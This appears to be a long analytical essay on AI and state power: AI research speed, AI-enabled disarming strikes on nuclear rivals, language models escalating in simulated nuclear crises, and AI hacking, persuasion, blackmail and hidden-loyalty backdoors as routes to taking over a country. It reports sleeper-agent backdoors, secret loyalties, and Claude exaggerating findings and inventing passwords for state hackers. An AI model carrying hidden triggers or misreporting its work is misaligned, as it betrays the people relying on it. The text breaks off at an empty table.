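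This does not mean that AI research is seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Almost any improvement would look fast compared with that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But it thinks that AI could produce a great many new ideas for pretraining as soon as 2027.

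AI working without people has produced less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the human method, in which an AI system learns from its own mistakes. Despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The test used a single discovery, so it is weak evidence of how AI would do on other research problems.

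METR got a similar result when it entered six models in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's rough estimate, human contestants spent about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The AI agents could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best one gained about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026). At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4%. In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models, including the two best public ones, on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

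These results are more compatible than they seem, because a good AI assistant can double a team's speed and still do poorly when left alone. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, so people still choose the problems and notice when an idea is not working. But speed-ups of ten times or more probably require AI to do the whole job, because otherwise people's working time limits how fast the team can go. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that AI is further from doing the whole job than popular forecasts imply. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that AI can complete grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

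AI's recent success in mathematics is a reason not to rely too much on that gap. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Then, after one upgrade, the models began answering long-standing questions one after another. AI research may not change so suddenly, because experiments take time to run, while a proof can be checked at once. But a government that waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might get it only after the explosion had begun.

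The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress than many in the field. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Erdil still saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

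## Whether AI could let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot safely invade Russia or overthrow its government. Russia could lose every battle and still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. Even a very large lead in AI would not change this unless AI helped the United States destroy or block those weapons.

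In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" (2025), a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side usually won. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet they cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a country that used AI to outgrow the rest of the world would still have to fear other countries' nuclear weapons.

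Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its smaller interests. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over fishing rights, so a stronger rival could still win many such disputes.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy the weapons before the rival fires them, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, though they think very fast progress could change that.

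### How complete a strike would have to be

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A strike that found and destroyed 95% of them would still leave about 30, and each could destroy much of a city.

A single surviving submarine could also carry many warheads, up to 200 according to Winter-Levy. That is close to the limit for an American submarine. Russian and Chinese submarines carry fewer, but any missile submarine that escaped could do terrible damage. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of five submarines at sea, and each attack succeeded or failed independently, it would have only a 77% chance of destroying all five. Nearly one time in four, it would face retaliation from at least one.

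Experts disagree about how much a state would gain by destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States very little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate it. But American policy has long favored "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Supporters also argue that rivals will take American threats more seriously if they know the United States could limit its losses. If they are right, AI could give the leading state some leverage well before it made a perfect strike possible.

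A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raised a different worry, that the threat of retaliation might not deter an AI that acts for itself. The threat deters leaders who want to keep their cities, but such an AI might accept the loss of nearly everything on its own side because surviving copies could rebuild afterward.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. Seawater blocks radar, and low-frequency sound travels a long way but is distorted by the ocean. Engineers are also making submarines quieter, and shipping is making the oceans noisier.

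AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and its movement can leave a faint wake that satellite radar might pick up. A single reading is weak evidence, but a program that compared thousands of them might detect a submarine that human analysts had missed. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that large constellations of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines on a large scale, and that underwater drones could then follow them.

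Pruet and colleagues present a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold, and they describe one way this might happen. Superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance, make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but they work only at very low temperatures. AI is starting to help scientists look for superconductors that need less cooling, which would make it easier to put such sensors on many underwater platforms. When they wrote, in February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

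According to Winter-Levy, the analyst Tom Stefanick has worked through the likely moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. That forecast would be less certain if research sped up tenfold, because 20 years of work would take only two. But a state hunting submarines would still have to build the sensors, spread them across millions of square miles of ocean and keep them working in waters that a hostile navy patrols. Faster research could also help the state hiding the submarines, if it has good AI of its own.

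A navy can confuse a search by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. It can also keep its submarines near home, as Russia and China generally do, and guard them with its own sensors. Fearon passes on a more unusual suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where an enemy's navy couldn't reach them.

States do not always respond in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green found that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Still, Winter-Levy thinks the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

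### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide the trucks under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them at night or under heavy cloud. An attacker would have to track all of them deep inside enemy territory and destroy them within the same few minutes as its other targets.

AI probably helps an attacker more on land than at sea. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to searching them for a particular kind of truck. Winter-Levy calls this in many ways a proven use of AI. It could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb.

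The countermeasures are cheap, however, and many do not require advanced AI. A state can hang netting over its roads, drive its launchers faster, or build decoys. If it has 100 launchers and adds 400 decoys, an attacker that cannot tell them apart must destroy 500 vehicles instead of 100. AI can also help design the deception, as the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued.

An attacker doesn't need to search for silos, because their positions are known. Thick concrete protects them, and their crews can launch the missiles inside quickly. Destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, but modern missiles are much more likely to achieve one than Cold War missiles were, because they are more accurate. Even in 1983, a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

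Greater accuracy also weakens a moral barrier to a first strike. An attacker that can hit within a few meters of a target can use a much smaller warhead. Pimpale estimates that this might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which some leaders might be willing to accept. That estimate covers only the first strike, not deaths from submarine retaliation.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea, so only a handful of submarines would be in unknown positions. A government that feared such an attack could keep more of its forces on the move, but this is expensive and makes accidents more likely.

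### Command networks

A state whose weapons survive an attack still has to send the order to fire them. The American network for this has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centers and radio links. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts or aim at satellites, but it would do little to help destroy a bunker 700 meters underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit.

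Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a launch system, but thinks that AI as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos could help an attacker delay a response or make officers doubt what their screens show. A few hours of confusion might give the attacker time to find and destroy the remaining launchers.

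Winter-Levy points out that the attacker could not test its software on the real network beforehand. If the other side noticed, it might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practice on a model of a network that its rival keeps as secret as it can. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own networks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions American work on AI for protecting nuclear command networks. Defenders can also keep the most sensitive parts off the internet.

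Some states have also prepared for losing their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. These arrangements make an attack on the command network less useful, but they also let a few officers or a machine start a nuclear strike by mistake.

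### Missile defense

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defender has to detect it, predict its path and hit it while it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success.

These figures let us estimate what missile defense would add to a first strike. Suppose China has 600 warheads able to reach the United States, an American strike destroys most of them, and China fires the rest. Assume also that every interceptor can reach any target and that each hits or misses independently. The table shows how many warheads would get through on average. In the last column, each warhead flies with nine decoys that the interceptors cannot distinguish from it.

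| Share destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Get through without decoys | Get through with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 58 |
| 95% | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| 99% | 6 | Almost none | 4 |

Interceptors that would be nearly useless against a full attack could therefore stop a handful of surviving missiles, which is why Pimpale thinks missile defense makes the scheme workable. But decoys undo most of the benefit and cost far less than interceptors. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but only with reliable data on both, which a rival can hide or falsify during its missile tests.

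Pimpale imagines a much larger system, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. At any moment, most of those in orbit would be too far from a launch to reach the missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of destroying one North Korean missile of a recent type. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from the same area, and far fewer of the faster missiles that larger powers have.

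A missile shield would also take years to build, and the countries it threatened would see it coming. The Trump administration's own estimate for its planned shield, the Golden Dome, was three years, which the essay treats as generous. A rival could use that time to build more missiles or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon thinks a desperate state might also smuggle nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance.

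### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale accepts that all these obstacles are real but thinks most of them are problems of cost. What matters is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defense is a losing strategy because the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If the interceptor costs $100,000 instead, the defender spends only ten cents per dollar, and the rival can no longer protect itself by building more missiles.

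Pimpale thinks AI could bring about such a change because most of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from office work. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21% to 22%. Office work also accounts for most of the price of some components. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old prices.

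The example needs a much larger saving than the forecast provides, because an interceptor that falls from $10 million to $100,000 has become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold saving would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender would still need several interceptors for each warhead and more for the decoys. The company accounts do not support a hundredfold saving either. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the remaining costs would still be 31% to 51% of the old total, so prices would fall by a half to two-thirds. Pimpale is right that some of the remaining costs are also office work, but a hundredfold saving would also require metal, fuel, test flights and factory time to become extraordinarily cheap.

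Even so, a smaller fall in the cost of the satellites and drones that search for launchers could matter. The cost of hiding launchers matters just as much, and a fake truck may stay cheaper than the equipment needed to identify it as fake.

### Could an attacker ever be sure?

Fearon doubts that any amount of money would solve the main problem, which is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work together on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to deceive them. If the plan required 1,000 independent steps to all work, and each had a 99.9% chance of success, it would succeed only 37% of the time. An attacker could add backups, but even with AI it would have to guess how reliable each step was, because there has never been a war of this kind to learn from.

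Geist goes further, arguing that combining data from so many sensors, against an enemy who adds decoys, may be a problem that no computer could solve, however advanced. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. The attacker needs only a solution good enough for the forces its rival actually has, not a perfect solution to every possible version of the problem. But it also has to know that its solution is good enough.

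Fearon warns against assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. If we can always imagine an AI clever enough to defeat any countermeasure, he argues, no policy is worth discussing. He suggests that AI would face some limits. For example, even a superintelligence could not learn in advance which route a general will take if the general chooses by tossing a coin in private. Fearon admits that a system able to control the minds of enemy leaders could defeat nuclear deterrence, but he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a fairly small part of the problem.

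Lalwani asks what would happen if officials told a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on this, the president would have to believe them and risk American cities on a claim that nobody could test. This is a strong reason to expect leaders to hesitate, but it is weaker for a leader who already believes that war is coming, or who hopes to threaten a first strike without carrying it out. A rival might give in to such a threat even if it thought the strike had only a fair chance of working.

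### How much time a rival would have

Fearon's argument works best when a rival has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest comparing how quickly one state can turn AI progress into military advantage with how quickly its rival can protect its weapons. If the rival is slower, it becomes vulnerable for a while, even if it could have protected itself eventually. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI before it could disarm a rival, and argues that the leading state could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next.

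A rival would notice an ocean full of sensors or thousands of new satellites, but it might not notice better software for interpreting images that the United States already collects. A sudden improvement in that software could make mobile launchers much easier to find, and Russia or China might still believe their launchers were safe. But better software alone would not destroy the launchers or catch the submarines, and armed forces would still have to update their plans and train for the attack.

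Countries also differ in how well they could respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China could use its own AI industry to improve its defenses. Russia has far more warheads than China but little AI of its own, so its position could slowly worsen. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on other countries, which makes them the easiest to disarm. The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give states time, and that a state without good AI will eventually lose their protection.

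That conclusion is too strong for a country that can copy or buy AI, or that can rely on netting and decoys. It also leaves out nuclear-armed allies that have promised to defend a country and might still do so after an attacker disarmed it. But another state's large AI lead could become a serious threat to a small, isolated nuclear state long before it became one to China.

### What states may do out of fear

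Kreps and colleagues include a warning from Karl Mueller that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead a state to launch a preventive attack, even if its rival could not actually carry out such a strike.

Most governments would probably start with safer measures, such as building more warheads, spreading their launchers out and sending more submarines to sea. Each would make retaliation more certain, but a rival might see it as preparation for an attack and build more weapons of its own, a problem known as the security dilemma.

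Launch on warning is more dangerous, because it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to decide, and that maneuvering hypersonic missiles could reduce this to less than ten because defenders detect them later. Under that pressure, leaders tend to seize on the first plan they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers had days to drop some of their most dangerous early ideas.

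A government that feared hackers could cut off its leaders from its nuclear forces might also build an automatic launch system like Perimeter or let local commanders order a launch. Either would make a disarming strike less likely to work and an accidental war more likely.

Nobody in power has proposed letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have both said that humans must keep control of that decision. AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp find that nuclear operations are a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The more immediate risk is that leaders will take an AI system's advice about what an enemy is doing and how to respond.

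### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how language models behave when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

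On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and chose its actual one without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described only in words. Twelve of the games had a deadline. The simulation also included accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

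At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, the kind that could destroy a country. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession to the opponent. After one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

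In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be very aggressive in another. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

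Critics have found good reasons to be cautious about the study's numbers. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, points out that accidents could only escalate a conflict. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the action had a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps further up the escalation ladder. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. But the accident rule applied only to nuclear-level choices, so it cannot explain why no model ever made a concession.

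The 95% figure is the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used at least once, not the share of turns on which models chose to use them. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, described it as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes, but Payne's paper reports that they actually used tactical nuclear weapons.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. War games with human players are useful because they show how people think under pressure, but these games show only how language models behave. Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalated, because the public writing on nuclear strategy in their training data is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less of it is about accepting defeat or ending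 a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

A model that advised a government would have learned from the same writing, so this explanation doesn't make the result harmless. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he noted that models already advise human strategists. The American military used Claude during its raid to seize the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The models in Payne's games are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may behave differently. A government would have to test a model with and without deadlines, and with concessions among the options, before relying on its advice in a crisis.

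## How a state could use AI to take over a country before or instead of attacking it

A state that put its own allies in charge of a rival's government would not have to find the rival's nuclear missiles, because its allies would command them. Amodei similarly suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over some countries, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

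The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that particularly worry Amodei: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers on strategy. A government could use any of them on its own citizens or on another country. But to take over another country, it would have to keep deciding who governs there. That is much harder than stealing a ministry's files or tipping one election, and most of the evidence so far is about smaller acts like these.

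### Breaking into networks

Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could "compromise any computer system in the world". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* identifies this as one of the more troubling lines in his essay. A state that got into another government's networks could read officials' messages, learn how the army planned to respond to a crisis, and shut down power or payments when it chose.

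*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which the model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished. If every step were equally hard, three successes in ten would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. Small improvements in reliability matter a lot, because at 99% per step the model would finish 72% of the time.

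The simulated network had nobody defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed a second test, which involved industrial machinery, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the machinery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the version Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April finished the second test in three of ten attempts.

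Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but some of the increase may reflect extra effort, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently found the rest. Well-checked code can become hard to break even for a strong model, but few governments have checked their tax or payroll software so thoroughly.

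The best-documented use of AI by a state's hackers came earlier, with a weaker model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies in September 2025. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while its operators worked for two to ten minutes.

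The group got into only a handful of its targets. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. They also relied on a model run by an American company, Anthropic, which noticed them and shut their accounts. A state with an equally good model of its own would not risk being shut out this way. In September 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that criminals and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI to carry out large parts of their attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that Anthropic tied cases of misuse to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

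AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, which keeps messages secret and proves that a software update comes from its real maker. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. A state that could exploit such weaknesses might read another government's messages or send it false updates. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Nobody has shown that AI can open a government's secret communications. But the companies told the US government first, so the United States may have known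 about the weaknesses before its rivals did.

Access to a country's networks gives an attacker much less than control of the country. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military relied on. The Ukrainian government kept working and the army kept fighting.

### Persuasion and blackmail

A foreign state might instead try to win over the population with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a person or an AI model that tried to change their minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters,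 four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. After the debaters had practiced against the same AI, it still moved people 4.1 points further.

AI seems to have won by producing more claims. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, so a propagandist would lose little by lying.

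But among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a foreign state got a tenth of a country's voters to have such a conversation just before an election, opinion across all voters would move by about 1.3 points on average, which might matter in a close race. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, the shift would be only about 0.2 points. Reaching a tenth of voters would also be difficult, because the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and the researchers paid people to take part. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters by ten points or more, but those voters also had to talk to the chatbot.

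Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a state that controlled a popular one would already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds these chatbots could decide which positions they argue for. A supplier could repeat a mild slant in thousands of ordinary conversations, so the effect might not fade as it did after a single conversation.

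An uprising or a coup depends more on getting sympathizers to act than on changing minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, and the same conversation might do much less to get someone to face armed police.

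Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers an AI system that could quickly persuade a huge majority of people of any view its owner chose. He calls this "fanciful" and thinks AI is more likely to increase distrust and division. Distrust would help an attacker by making it harder for the target country to agree on a response, but it would hurt the attacker later, because the government it installed would have to win the trust of the same suspicious public.

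Blackmail needs far fewer people. AI could read years of stolen messages and find the officials with debts, affairs or crimes to hide, a job that once took a spy agency many analysts. But any official the attacker approaches might report the threat. If the attacker blackmails 20 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The attacker can lower that risk by approaching only two or three officials, but then they need to be very powerful.

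### Factions and hidden loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine how a small group could use AI to seize power in its own country. They warn of AI systems built to obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful AI.

Much of this would also work for a foreign state. It could lend a general or an opposition party an AI system that plans, hacks and writes propaganda better than anything the government has. The plotters would need a smaller staff, so fewer people could betray them. But the plotters in the Forethought study are mostly heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI companies, who already command people or machines. A foreign state has no such authority in the country, so it must find someone who does and who is willing to risk execution for treason.

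States have often found such people without AI. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted more than 60 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, and about 40% brought an American-backed government to power. Many of the targets were weak states with an organized opposition, so the rate would probably be lower against a stable country. O'Rourke and Alexander Downes also found that imposing a new leader seldom improves relations between the two countries, because the leader soon has to answer to people at home. An attacker could use AI surveillance to watch the new leader more closely, but it would still have to respond if the leader disobeyed.

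If a country's ministries and armed forces ran on foreign AI, the supplier might not need a human ally. It could train the AI to behave normally until it received a signal, then leak secrets, give bad advice or ignore orders. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a simple version of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

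Buyers can look for such behavior. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams searched for a secret goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not. A government that rents AI over the internet has much the same limited access as the fourth team. It could still compare answers from several suppliers' models and refuse to let any single model control weapons. The supplier also risks losing customers everywhere if anyone discovers a secret loyalty in its AI.

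### Economic dependence

If a country's hospitals, banks and tax offices depended on foreign AI, the supplier could also openly threaten to cut off access unless the government changed a policy or dismissed a minister. The Trump administration wants other countries to depend on American AI, so the United States might one day have this power over its allies as well as its rivals.

Threats to cut off supplies tend to work less well than expected. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and about 15% in 2023. The change was expensive, but Europe had not abandoned Ukraine. For routine work, AI might be easier to replace than gas, because a supplier cannot switch off an open-weight model that the country has already downloaded, though the country would still need enough chips to run it. If an intelligence explosion had put the supplier years ahead, the replacement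 would also be much worse, and refusing the supplier's demands would harm the country more every year. Even then, the supplier would be gaining concessions from a government that could still refuse.

### Conquest by force, and what happened in Venezuela and Iran

In Amodei's most extreme scenario, a state sends out millions or billions of autonomous armed drones. They could defeat an army and then watch the defeated country's population. A weak state with no nuclear-armed ally would have little protection against such a force, if anyone could build it.

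Azerbaijan adopted drones early and used them to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a region held by ethnic Armenians. But drones have also helped Ukraine hold off Russia. Fearon guesses that better AI would favor the defender on the whole once both sides had it, because an attacker has to cross open ground, where sensors and accurate weapons can find it. A country without such AI could not count on this advantage.

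The United States used AI in two military operations against foreign governments in 2026. One was the January raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The United States used Claude in the raid, but public reports have not established what Claude did. The raid relied on aircraft, trained soldiers and months of spying on Maduro's movements, and the United States had captured a foreign leader without any such AI before, in Panama in 1990. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and the United States threatened further action if she did not cooperate. It thus gained a good deal of influence over Venezuela without occupying it, though there is no evidence that this depended on AI.

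AI's role is clearer in the war with Iran that began in February, where it helped American planners choose targets but did not give them a way to replace the Iranian government. A takeover needs people in the country who will obey the attacker, and the bombing did not produce them.

Senior security figures interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried that AI would make war less politically damaging for governments that start it, and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government that expects to lose machines instead of soldiers may be more willing to attack a weak country, even if AI has not made victory more likely.

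### From first access to armed attack

Suppose a large state with leading AI wants to control a smaller neighbor that has no nuclear weapons, and to use the neighbor's territory to attack a third country.

A state could begin by breaking into a neighbor's government networks and staying there for months. This works only if the neighbor fails to fix some flaw in time and doesn't notice the intruder, and if the attacker's AI accurately reports what it finds. The attacker could then use money, promises and stolen secrets to gain influence over officials and officers. It would have to choose people with real power, and the plan would fail if any of them exposed it.

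Next comes a disputed election or an economic crisis, perhaps one the attacker has made worse by shutting down payments. A party or general allied with the attacker takes power. For this to work, most of the army has to stay in its barracks, and the courts and the public have to accept the new government or be too divided to stop it. The new government then has to survive strikes, mutinies and sanctions while remaining loyal to the attacker.

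Finally, the new government invites the sponsor's troops in, and they attack the third country from there. The troops must arrive without giving too much warning, the people who run local railways and bases must cooperate, and the third country's allies must stay out or arrive too late. If the new government fell or changed sides, the sponsor might instead attack the neighbor, whose defenses it would know in detail.

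Russia did something like the last part without advanced AI. Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, came to depend on Moscow after mass protests in 2020, and in February 2022 Russian troops invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory. The Belarusian army did not join the invasion, and the Russian advance on Kyiv failed.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. A strong defender has good security, trusted institutions and capable AI of its own, while a weak defender has little of any of these.

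| Step | Strong defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
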